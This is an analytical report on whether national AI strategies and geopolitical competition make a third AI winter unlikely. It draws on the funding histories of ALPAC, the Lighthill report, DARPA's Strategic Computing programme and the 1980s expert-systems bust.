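# Whether state AI strategies and geopolitical competition make another AI winter unlikely

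## What an AI winter is, and why states are said to prevent one

An AI winter is a long period in which funders withdraw from artificial intelligence because they have lost confidence in it. Historians usually count two. The first set in during the 1970s, after the American and British governments cut their support for research. The second followed the collapse of the market for expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) at the end of the 1980s. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) dates the end of this second winter to the mid-1990s and describes researchers who called their work "informatics" or "analytics" to avoid the words "artificial intelligence".

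The present boom is far larger than either of the earlier ones, so a third winter would cost far more. Many people think one could not easily happen. They argue that the United States, China and other states now treat AI as a strategic asset, and that none of them will cut back while a rival continues. The strength of this argument depends partly on how one defines a winter.

### The 1984 panel

The term came into print through a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin. The chair, Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott, told the audience that some colleagues already spoke of an "AI Winter". *The Dark Ages of AI*, the published transcript (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), opens with his worst case, which he thought unlikely and which starts with the failure of two state programmes. Within five years, the Strategic Computing Initiative,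 run by the US Defense Department's research agency DARPA, would collapse because its autonomous vehicles did not run. Japan's Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers would lead nowhere, and the Japanese government would leave computing. Start-ups would fail, large companies would lose interest, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI.

The panel's transcript does not contain the chain of events that popular histories often credit to two of the speakers, Roger Schank of Yale and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, in which researchers turn pessimistic, the press follows, funders cut, and serious research ends. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and was scared of big business instead. He said companies were staffing AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject, and that when those groups produced little, the companies'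 presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense, over the heads of DARPA's staff. McDermott doubted that disappointment leads to cuts. He went through four expectations that funders might wrongly hold, about what AI systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed, and how well the finished systems would perform. In each case he thought funders would end up better informed and keep funding AI.

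Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, offered an early version of the argument that state commitment will prevent an AI winter. The Army, Navy and Air Force were all starting AI efforts, and the intelligence agencies were seriously considering the technology. He said government funding is hard to start but tends to continue for a while once it has begun. When a questioner reminded him that DARPA had dropped its speech-understanding programme in the 1970s, he put the chances of a repeat at "nil". By 1988 Strategic Computing, a DARPA programme, had stopped new spending on AI. His bad forecast is a reason to give little weight to officials' confidence in their own programmes, though it does not refute today's argument, since the sums, the rivals and the technology have all changed.

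### Prices, spending and belief

People use the word "winter" loosely. In a discussion published by AIhub (2020), one researcher separated three meanings: a cooling of overheated expectations, a fall in funding, and a lack of progress. Another replied that the word usually means a fall in funding, and that he would see government money drying up as the serious sign. Fortune (2025) uses the word for waning enthusiasm combined with vanishing investment. Lack of progress is a poor criterion because research can go well when money is short. Toosi and colleagues point out that many groups took up backpropagation, the main method for training neural networks, during the second winter.

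An AI winter is a lasting, field-wide collapse in funding together with a loss of belief in the technology. It differs from a share-price correction, which is a fall of more than 10% from a recent high, and from a funding downturn, which is a fall in the money spent on AI research, companies or infrastructure. A correction can easily happen without a funding downturn. In January 2025 investors panicked briefly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, but the largest American technology companies went on to spend at least $300 billion on AI infrastructure that year. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a study for the London think tank Chatham House, gives that figure and cites projections of up to $700 billion for 2026.

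Talk of a "bubble" tends to blur these distinctions. Nextgov's *The AI bubble in Defense* (2025) defines the bursting of an AI bubble as a steep drop in company valuations and private investment that slows the technology's development. This definition combines a correction with a downturn and leaves out what governments do next. The difference between a correction and a downturn matters in practice because AI share prices fell during 2026.

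There is no accepted threshold for when a downturn in AI becomes a winter. In *The prospect of an AI winter* (2023), Grunewald defined one as a drop of at least half in annual global AI investment, but acknowledged that this definition is broader than the word "winter" implies. This report uses a stricter test, adopted only for its own purposes. It counts a downturn as an AI winter when total AI funding, public and private, has fallen by at least half in real terms for two years or more, and funders cite disappointment with AI as a reason.

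The definition counts public money because otherwise a state that stepped in for departing investors would appear to have changed nothing. The two-year condition excludes a brief panic, and the condition about reasons excludes a fall caused by a war, a banking crisis or a legal pause on AI development. For instance, Bego notes that the war in Iran threatened to delay data-centre construction and weaken the Gulf states' commitment to AI investment. A slump caused by the war alone would count as a downturn, not a winter.

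Half of $700 billion is $350 billion, roughly what the same group of companies spent in 2025. AI could therefore meet the test for a winter and still have more money than at any time before the mid-2020s. A winter in this sense would be a collapse from the level companies and investors had planned for, and funding need not be as scarce as it was in the 1970s.

### Four premises

People were already asking about another AI winter before the present boom. Sebastian Schuchmann published the essay "Probability of an Approaching AI Winter" on Medium in August 2019. A chapter on AI winters from the reference publisher Salem Press, which uses the essay as its source document, reports that several prominent researchers then believed a new winter was beginning. Beijing had adopted a national AI plan in 2017, but some leading investors still expected a winter in China in December 2019, according to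 DigiChina's *Could an ‘AI Winter’ Be on the Horizon for China?* (2019). No winter came, and the obvious explanation is the success of large language models. Private companies did most to develop those models, so the episode is weak evidence about whether national strategies protect the field.

Bego gives the clearest recent statement of the case that they do. AI's importance in geopolitical competition, she writes, could sustain current spending for longer, because the companies that benefit come to look "too big to fail" from a geostrategic point of view. Governments would then feel pressure to keep the market afloat and might take over some of the infrastructure spending. She presents this as a possibility, and her forecast is for longer-lasting investment, which is a weaker claim than that a winter cannot occur. To get from there to the stronger claim, one needs four premises:

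1. States regard AI as strategic.
2. Rivalry makes it costly for any one of them to quit alone.
3. States can replace enough of the private money that leaves.
4. Their commitment survives disappointing results.

The easiest of these claims to support is that states regard AI as strategic, at least judging by what they declare. In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy to speed up military AI. But The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* observes that the budget did not follow, and that Washington was trimming agencies and funding needed to carry the strategy out. The origin of the belief is also in question. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories of an arms race cast AI developers as strategic assets and justify aggressive investment. Its example is Stargate, the plan for $500 billion of American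 AI infrastructure that President Trump endorsed. By April 2026 Bego was calling that commitment "apparently dormant". Budgets and purchases are therefore better evidence of a state's commitment than strategy documents.

Rivalry shapes what leaders say. In September 2026, a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter rules. He answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). His answer is a reason to expect the US government to be slow to restrain AI companies. It is weaker evidence that the government would fund them in a slump, because declining to regulate an industry costs the Treasury nothing.

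How much a state loses by falling behind is also disputed. The economist Jason Furman told Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, that being first will probably matter only in some areas. Where a follower can copy the leader cheaply, a state loses less by cutting back. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026), written as Trump and Xi Jinping prepared to continue their AI talks at a summit in Shenzhen, questions how real the race is. The premise also concerns a state that cuts back alone, and two governments that did so together would avoid most of the loss.

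The third premise, about replacement, depends partly on how much of the funding the government already supplies. If a government supplies more than half of all AI funding and keeps its spending constant, total funding cannot fall by half, even if every private investor leaves. China seems to be in that position. Bego cites an estimate of $98 billion for AI investment there in 2025, of which about $56 billion came from the government. Losing the rest would cut the total by 43%. In a country whose government supplies a tenth of the money, a 56% fall in private funding would halve the total unless the government spent more. If private funding vanished, the government would have to spend five times as much as before to hold the total at half its old level.

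Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) draws a similar contrast between the two countries. It argues that China is better insulated from a crash because its AI sector is funded by a mixture of state investment, subsidies and private capital, and because its developers favour small, cheap, open models. American companies would face a financial squeeze, lay off staff, raise prices and turn towards defence and national-security contracts, where government spending is reliable. The article's prediction of trouble rested on the claim that language models had reached a plateau, which has not held up, but its account of who would suffer most does not depend on that claim. However, this account concerns the countries' relative positions, not total investment worldwide. By Bego's figures, companies based in the United States attracted about 75% of the world's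 venture capital for AI in 2025 and Chinese companies about 5%, so the world total could still halve even if Beijing kept its own sector's funding intact.

For the United States, much depends on whether defence money could replace lost investment. Bego thinks it currently could not, because the military market is too small to make up for a fall in general AI spending. She adds that a collapse of confidence in large language models would not automatically lead buyers to military AI. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was more hopeful in Breaking Defense's *For defense AI, bubble, bubble, toil and … bargains?*, saying that firms at risk of going bust might welcome the government as a dependable source of funds. But he and the other experts in that article were discussing what the Pentagon might gain from a crash, such as talent and willing partners, and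 it would spend much less on such bargains than the investors it replaced.

Nextgov raises a different doubt, about whether the American government would fund basic AI research. It has the capital, but its support for basic science has been waning, though AI is a partial exception. Defence agencies once funded most basic AI research and could take it over again, and China, India or the Gulf states could do so if Washington did not. Current government spending and promises to companies in trouble will show how far governments could replace other funding.

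The last premise, that commitment survives disappointment, matters most because a winter by definition involves disappointment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) partly supports it. Officials who dismiss superintelligence as fantasy may still want to lead in an important "normal" technology, and that aim will appear to justify at least some of the same actions as a belief in superintelligence would. Those actions may be too few to prevent a winter. Bego expects that a market correction could shift competition from the most advanced models to cheaper ones and to spreading AI through the economy. A government could remain fully committed to AI in that sense while total spending fell by half.

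The historical record also offers little support for the idea that states prevent AI winters. To do so, public funding would have to move against expectations, but two accounts describe it moving with them. HIIG's *AI in the hype cycle* (2019) describes governments that spent heavily on AI during periods of hype and withheld money when public and political interest faded. A historian's column in Communications of the ACM recalls that "a flood of public money" helped drive the boom of the 1980s, just before the bubble burst.

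### Other reasons to doubt a winter

Many people who think a winter unlikely do not rely on states for their argument. *AI Winter Sets In*, an article from around 2020 on the site of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argues that a winter is unlikely because AI earns revenue and depends less than ever on government funding. This is nearly the opposite of the argument from state strategies. Fenollosa (2025), in *The end of the winters*, considers a new winter close to impossible because today's models would remain useful even if they never improved again. He expects an "AI autumn" at worst, but this could include a severe loss of capital, after which researchers would build smaller and more efficient models. His disagreement with the pessimists is therefore partly about what counts as a winter.

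Grunewald put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%, for technical and commercial reasons. Looking back at the earlier winters, he judged that investors would have kept paying, even through a recession and without academic grants, if AI had produced good results. In Built In's *What Is AI Winter?*, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge likewise traces winters to people failing to deliver what they promised. The analyst who wrote the Nextgov article had reached a related conclusion two years earlier. In The National Interest's *Are We Due for an AI Winter?* he acknowledged a geopolitical "scramble" over generative AI, but held that in America the technology would "survive, thrive, or die primarily" in the commercial market.

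If these writers are right, state strategies make little difference while AI sells well, because private investors will fund it anyway. The strategies would matter if customers and investors lost faith in AI, and governments would then have to keep paying for a technology that the market had just devalued.

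## Government cuts to AI research, 1966 to 1974

AI had almost no customers in its first two decades. Governments paid for nearly all of the research, and most of the money came from the American military during the Cold War. American and British funders nevertheless cut or redirected much of their support between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with whether AI worked. These cuts suggest that rivalry between states does not reliably protect a technology's funding when results disappoint.

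In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh explains why the field depended on so few officials. A handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the early work. They needed large, expensive computers and for decades produced little that a company could sell, so researchers had to persuade a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close.

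### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation had an unusually clear strategic purpose, which was to let Americans read Soviet science. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English. *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment Demonstrated in January 1954* recounts that the organiser, Léon Dostert, chose Russian for political reasons. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and translated 49 sentences that the team had picked beforehand. The larger aim was to translate any Russian technical text into English indistinguishable from an American scientist's. At hearings published as the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960), members of Congress compared American programmes with research abroad, especially in the Soviet Union.

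In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the three agencies paying for machine translation research. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned, according to *ALPAC*, a retrospective by Hutchins (1996).

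The committee's report, ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), covers translation as a whole. The committee accepted that research can deserve support as good science, but it thought the sponsors had mostly paid for practical results. It therefore asked whether machines would save money, do the job better or meet an operational need. It cited a test in which people read different translations of the same Russian documents. In physics, readers of raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editing narrowed the gap but raised the cost. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while a government translation bureau, the Joint Publications Research Service, charged $16 per 1,000 English words. The Air Force took 109 days to translate an average document, while the bureau guaranteed 50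 pages in 15 days.

The committee's findings on demand matter more for the strategic argument. The bureau had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Committee members had not met any intelligence organisation that wanted more money for human translation, and they heard that analysts had no time to read more than they already received. "Perhaps our attitude might be different if there were some pressing need," they wrote, but they found none. They did not dispute that the United States should read Soviet science, but concluded that people could translate it better and more cheaply than machines.

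The committee's appendix on funding, which the National Academies published online as *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, puts total spending at $19.8 million by 1965 and breaks down the Defense Department's share by year. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is more accurate for American research on machine translation, because the appendix's total includes loosely related work and, probably, a good deal of computer equipment bought by the Air Force.

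| Fiscal year | Air Force ($ thousand) | Navy ($ thousand) | Army ($ thousand) | Total ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 927 | 50 | 225 | 1,202 |
| 1962 | 561 | 75 | 110 | 746 |
| 1963 | 600 | 130 | 175 | 905 |
| 1964 | 2,045 | 150 | 230 | 2,425 |
| 1965 | 680 | 150 | 175 | 1,005 |

Much of the decline in machine translation funding came before the ALPAC report of November 1966, which popular accounts blame for killing the field. The Defense Department's spending fell by 59% between fiscal 1964 and fiscal 1965, which ended more than a year before the report appeared. That comparison exaggerates the trend because 1964 was an exceptional year, but the Air Force had already cut its spending by 63% between 1959 and 1962. Nelson (1967), reporting for Science, wrote that sponsors had been losing hope and reducing funds for four or five years. The Georgetown project, whose system the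 committee singled out for criticism, had received no funding since 1963. The report seems to have confirmed sponsors' existing loss of confidence and made it much harder to reverse.

The government then gradually withdrew its support. It had supported 17 institutions between 1956 and 1965 (Roberts 1974), but only five projects still had support in autumn 1970. Slocum (1985) counts three government-funded projects in 1973 and none by late 1975. Individual officials could delay this withdrawal. According to a University of Texas history, Zbigniew Pankowicz of the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center kept the technology alive by funding the university's own centre and another project.

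ALPAC had not asked for all of these cuts. Pierce recommended that the NSF spend $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, partly because his colleagues feared that officials would read their report as a reason to stop everything. Slocum reports that spending on long-term research in the subject fell instead. Reviewers who want money moved from one line of AI research to another cannot be sure that the second will receive it.

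It is harder to judge whether the agencies were wrong to cut funding. Government offices kept using the existing translation systems, and an official at Oak Ridge National Laboratory told Nelson that its scientists were satisfied with unedited machine translations because they came quickly. But the director of the Georgetown project predicted in the same article that "freely usable" machine translation would arrive within four or five years, and it did not. In *The Future of MT*, Troike (1976) thought that the committee's conclusion was not strictly justified but that the cut was well timed, because researchers had already done most of what the computers and linguistics of the day allowed.

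### The Mansfield Amendment and ARPA

The rest of American AI depended mainly on ARPA, later renamed DARPA. In the 1960s ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than everyone else in the world combined, and most of that money went to MIT and Stanford. Haigh writes that ARPA chose well-connected groups without formal competition and did not hold them to specific results. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT. He funded MIT generously and later returned to run an ARPA-funded project there.

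Congress helped to end this arrangement. Most accounts point to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military purpose, though Haigh dates the explicit ban on ARPA funding other work to legislation of 1973. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress worried that the military was gaining too much power over university research, and they wanted civilian agencies such as the NSF to take over more of the basic science. These concerns had little to do with AI, but DARPA's money for AI now needed a military justification and came with more conditions.

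The evidence for how much funding researchers lost is poor. According to the standard account, money for AI projects was hard to find by 1974. The figure writers often quote comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who told the author Daniel Crevier years later that people at DARPA had talked of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting their "two-million-dollar-a-year contracts" to almost nothing. Moravec blamed his colleagues, who had promised more in each proposal because they felt they could not promise less than in the last one. This second-hand recollection about a few large contracts supports the view that some officials had lost patience, but it does not show how far total funding fell.

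The Cold War gave the Pentagon a reason to fund AI, but Congress restricted what the Pentagon could fund, partly because the Vietnam War was unpopular. A government can thus cut a field's funding without judging the field a failure or conceding anything to a rival.

### Speech understanding at Carnegie Mellon

In 1971 ARPA (later DARPA) began a five-year programme to build systems that could understand speech from a limited vocabulary in near real time. Carnegie Mellon University was one of the main contractors. According to the familiar story, DARPA wanted a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands and believed the researchers had promised one, but the program it got recognised English only when the words were spoken in a particular order. DARPA felt cheated, and in 1974 it cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year.

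The dates in this story do not fit the programme's timetable. When the five-year programme ended in 1976, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, Hearsay-II and Harpy, alongside systems from two other groups of contractors. Harpy came closest to the original goals. A decision not to pay for a further round fits these dates better than a cancellation in 1974, and the claim that DARPA felt betrayed seems to rest on later recollection. There is little doubt that DARPA dropped the work, since this came up at the 1984 panel.

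The episode also shows that setting a deadline and a target for mission-directed research has the side effect of giving the funder an obvious date on which to stop, which an open-ended grant does not. Harpy's builders had come near the programme's target partly by writing a great deal of information about the expected sentences into the system, which made it hard to use for anything else. The military remained interested in talking to machines, and commercial speech recognition later used techniques that Carnegie Mellon had developed.

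### The Lighthill report

In Britain most university scientists depended on one civilian body, the Science Research Council. In September 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician famous for his work on fluids, to assess AI's "achievements, its practitioners, its promise and its needs" (Centre for Scientific Archives, *LIGHTHILL, (Michael) James*). According to McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, the assessment was meant to help the council decide on requests for AI grants. Lighthill had never worked in the field. He described his report as a lay person's view after two months with the literature (Lighthill (1972), in *Lighthill Report*), and later claimed expenses for 39 days' work.

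Lighthill sorted the research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, which covered practical tasks such as reading printed characters or guiding missiles. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and behaviour. Category B, for "bridge" or "building robots", was supposed to connect the two in a general science of machine intelligence. He found real but limited success in A and C and very little in B. He thought the main obstacle was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast with the size of the problem that a more powerful computer hardly helps. He praised SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd at MIT that could hold a conversation about toy blocks, but warned against generalising from one success. He expected that within 25 years A and C would merge into neighbouring subjects and researchers would abandon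 B.

The council published the *Lighthill Report* in 1973 together with replies (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The replies were divided. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins agreed that the best reason to fund AI was that it could help explain human thought, but he thought Lighthill focused too much on the brain's hardware and too little on its software. Donald Michie, who had built up the Edinburgh laboratory that was the centre of British AI, complained that Lighthill was unqualified and had worked in haste. John McCarthy, at Stanford, wrote that most AI researchers would "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately" if they took his categories seriously.

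According to the standard account, the council then ended its support for AI at most British universities, and research continued only at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Accounts usually list the surviving departments but give no funding figures, so the size of the cut is unclear.

Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to challenge the standard account's view that the report was also an independent expert's verdict on a failing technology. Lighthill had always believed that the best research stays close to practical problems, so a science of intelligence in general was unlikely to impress him. Agar also shows that the council gave him a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) accepts this finding but regards Lighthill's conclusions as clear whatever the influence on him. Agar finds it ironic that Michie had divided the field into almost the same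 three parts for the same council in the 1960s, and concludes that Lighthill must have taken the scheme from Michie, directly or indirectly.

Haigh goes further than Agar, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Evidence of a steer is too weak to establish that. Still, a letter Lighthill wrote in 1982 suggests that the quarrels at Edinburgh were prominent in his thinking. He claimed that his report had allowed AI there to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He also accused AI's advocates of wanting it to dabble in the thriving neurosciences "at the expense of British industry". Lighthill evidently did consider the national interest, but he judged it by what AI could do for industry.

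### Whether the 1970s were a winter

Haigh argues more broadly that the first AI winter never happened. He looked for evidence about the whole field, whereas earlier writers had relied on the memories of people at its leading laboratories. His best data are the membership figures for SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s. American AI researchers founded their own association in 1979.

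Haigh suggests that the cuts fell hardest on the few laboratories that had received large, informal grants from DARPA. He thinks their bad years came to be seen as the whole field's because their staff and graduates later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. He also doubts that Lighthill's attack on a single controversial laboratory could have caused an international collapse. His next column for Communications of the ACM places the real winter after the boom of the 1980s.

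These figures are strong evidence against the claim that interest in AI collapsed in the 1970s, but weaker evidence about funding. A student or a programmer in industry could join an interest group without holding a grant, so membership could nearly triple while research budgets fell. Funding also depends most on what funders believe, and officials at DARPA could be exasperated with AI while researchers were enthusiastic about it.

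The 1970s have not been shown to meet the strict test for a winter. No total for the field shows that funding halved, and disappointment was not Congress's reason for restricting ARPA. American machine translation comes much closer to meeting the test. Its sponsors lost faith, an official committee publicly explained why, and the number of government-funded projects fell to zero. But it was one branch of the field in one country. The period is perhaps best described as a severe winter in machine translation, a hard decade for a few elite laboratories and much of British AI, and growth elsewhere.

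### Strategic importance and a single kind of patron

Even on Haigh's reading, the period fits poorly with the premise that strategic importance protects funding. Machine translation is the clearest case. The Soviet Union remained the main rival of the United States, and American agencies still wanted to read Russian, but they stopped funding the research because they had come to doubt that it would help and had a cheaper alternative. Rivalry gave them a lasting reason to pursue the goal, but a reason to fund a particular technology only while they thought it was the best way to reach that goal.

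The cuts of the 1970s are a weaker test, because it is doubtful that governments then regarded AI as strategic. Haigh sees the field's founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. McCarthy visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s. Agar notes that a 1972 meeting beside Loch Tay in Scotland involved both ARPA and an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. That meeting would probably not have taken place if either government had thought the other's lead in AI would be dangerous. Relations between the superpowers were also easing at the time. Today's governments describe AI itself as the object of the competition, which should make it harder for them to drop, although they might still replace an expensive approach with a cheaper one.

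The larger difference is that funding now comes from many sources. In 1966 a sceptical committee, ALPAC, could help to end a branch of AI research because the readers of its report controlled nearly all the money. Today many companies and investors make separate decisions, and paying customers give them information that ALPAC did not have. An official report is therefore much less likely to cause a collapse. But private funding is less secure in some respects, because investors expect a return and can all lose confidence at once, whereas ARPA could support research for a decade without a product.

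A second kind of funder can also shorten an AI winter. Hutchins faults ALPAC for considering only the needs of American scientists and agencies and overlooking demand from commerce and industry. The translation project at the University of Texas ran out of government money in 1975. By his account, it restarted three years later with funding from Siemens, the German engineering company.

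## The international computing race of the 1980s and its collapse

In the 1980s governments openly competed to build intelligent computers. Japan announced a national project, and the United States, Britain and the European Community started large programmes partly in reply. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and DARPA began cutting its AI research soon afterwards, although American politicians were still worried about Japan. This period is the closest precedent for today's situation because the rival state programmes came before the bust.

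### Japan's project and the replies to it

Japan's trade and industry ministry set aside about $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort that began in 1982. Engineers defined earlier generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips. The fifth was meant to hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason. The project's designers planned to write knowledge as statements in formal logic and build computers with many processors that would draw inferences from those statements in parallel.

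Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, proposed an American programme in September 1982. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that he used competition with Japan to justify the size of the budget. He noted that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI, and that they had overtaken American makers of memory chips within a decade. AI, he wrote, was "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". The resulting Strategic Computing Initiative spent just over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA commissioned the book and later withdrew its funding, so Roland and Shiman had unusual access to people and records without having to produce an official account.

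| Programme | Period | Money | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | About $850 million planned | Computers that reason, converse, translate and interpret pictures |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion spent | Faster chips, parallel computers and AI for military use |
| Alvey (Britain) | From 1983 | £350 million planned, part of it from industry | Chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems, better interfaces |
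| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | 1984–1988 | About 1.5 billion ECU (a forerunner of the euro), half of it from industry | Chips, software, advanced information processing, office and factory systems |

American companies organised as well. In 1982 the chairman of Control Data Corporation called together eighteen industry leaders, who set up MCC, a joint research company. Its members invested $300 million over the next eight years, and Congress relaxed antitrust law to protect such ventures.

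Alvey brought large-scale funding back to British AI ten years after the Lighthill report, but the government did not pay for the second phase that Alvey's supporters wanted. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu took control of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker. ESPRIT lasted longer, with further phases until 1998. It drew companies and universities from different countries into joint projects, but European computer makers did not catch up with their American and Japanese rivals. AI was only a small part of ESPRIT, so its survival through the AI winter is weak evidence that state commitment protects AI.

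### What DARPA promised

Kahn wanted to pay for research on chips, parallel computers and AI, and to let the uses emerge from the results. His director, Robert Cooper, did not think he could persuade Congress to fund that. When Cooper privately raised the idea with influential members and their aides, they were receptive but told him to come back with a clear, hard-hitting proposal. Cooper therefore insisted on military products by set dates. Kahn objected that nobody could schedule discoveries, and compared the demand to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe in advance what they would find.

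Cooper mostly won. In its October 1983 plan, *Strategic computing*, DARPA undertook to create "a new generation of machine-intelligence technology" for critical defence problems. It chose three applications: an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a battle-management system for the Navy. The vehicle would travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back. DARPA estimated that this would take a program with about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules a second. Existing programs had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 a second.

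According to an earlier draft, success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", but the applications teams had to start designing their systems before these had happened. Roland and Shiman regard this as a basic flaw, because DARPA never settled how research results would reach the people who needed them. They count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted.

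### Expert systems and the cost of rules

Most of the commercial excitement was about expert systems. An expert system has a knowledge base of facts and if-then rules, and an inference engine that applies the rules to a particular case. The engine can reason forwards from the data to a conclusion, or backwards from a possible conclusion to the data that would support it. DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford began in 1965, worked out the likely structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. XCON, which Carnegie Mellon delivered to Digital Equipment Corporation in 1980, helped the company configure computers for customers' orders. By the mid-1980s the company estimated that XCON was saving it $40 million a year.

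Writing the rules was expensive because programmers had to interview specialists, work out how they reasoned and turn that into code, then start again for each new subject. The 475 rules in MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections, took 20 person-years to produce, a rate of about 24 per person-year. At that rate, the 20,000 rules that DARPA expected to need for naval battle management would have taken more than 800 person-years. Better tools could have greatly reduced this work, and DARPA paid two Californian companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to develop general-purpose systems that programmers could fill with knowledge from any field. Neither company managed to combine all the necessary abilities in one program.

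Once built, an expert system needed constant upkeep. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) recounts that John McCarthy criticised such systems as "brittle", meaning that a small advance in knowledge or change in practice could make one obsolete or too narrow to use. The programs could not learn, so people had to revise the rules by hand, and the effects of a change became harder to predict as the number of rules grew. Even XCON eventually became too expensive to maintain.

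Expert systems were still useful to people who understood their limits. Many companies reported good returns, and a 1997 estimate put the number of stand-alone systems in use at more than 12,000. The National Research Council blames part of the disappointment on the name "expert system", which led buyers to expect more than a set of rules about a narrow subject could deliver.

### The end of the Lisp machine

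The AI industry's hardware business collapsed first. Most American AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language designed for manipulating symbols, which ran slowly on ordinary computers. Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. and a few larger companies sold expensive workstations built for it. Sun Microsystems and others then produced general-purpose workstations that ran Lisp well, and by 1987 some desktop computers were as powerful as the specialised machines. Customers no longer had a reason to pay more, and a market worth about half a billion dollars disappeared within roughly a year. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

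State money had helped build this market. Strategic Computing attracted venture capital to AI, and the National Research Council describes the Lisp-machine business as clearly tied to the programme. DARPA also bought Lisp machines for its researchers just as the field was turning to ordinary workstations. The agency soon began buying workstations instead, which made sense for the research but didn't help the Lisp-machine manufacturers.

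The fall in hardware sales is poor evidence that AI itself had failed, because AI programs became cheaper to run. But investors in the companies still lost their money, and the technology's reputation suffered. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1994 article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, the term had once "worked magic" on venture capitalists and customers but later became "poison". Companies that used AI found it wise to hide it.

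### DARPA's cuts

DARPA's computing budget first fell for reasons unrelated to AI. In December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. He exempted the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile-defence programme, so the rest of the Defense Department had to absorb its share. Between January and July 1986, DARPA's computing offices lost 31% of that year's budget. Rivalry with the Soviet Union thus protected missile defence at the expense of computing research. Within Strategic Computing, the AI research programme lost far less than parallel computing. Its budget dropped from $21.5 million to $19.8 million in 1986 and recovered to $22.9 million in 1987.

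The cuts aimed at AI began after Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987. Schwartz believed that AI was possible in principle, but that existing methods would not scale up to hard problems and more money would not supply the missing ideas. He wanted DARPA to wait for promising technology as a surfer waits for a wave, and thought Strategic Computing had been swimming against the current. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed him three years of measured progress in speech recognition, navigation and language processing, he replied that he "didn't see any new ideas".

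DARPA's computing office budgeted $47 million for AI and robotics in 1987, counting both basic research and Strategic Computing. By 1989 Schwartz had reduced this to less than $31 million, a cut of about a third, or roughly 40% after inflation. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. Schwartz also ended the autonomous land vehicle project. Craig Fields, then a senior DARPA official, backed him and pressed for further cuts, but later restored much of the basic AI research funding for 1991.

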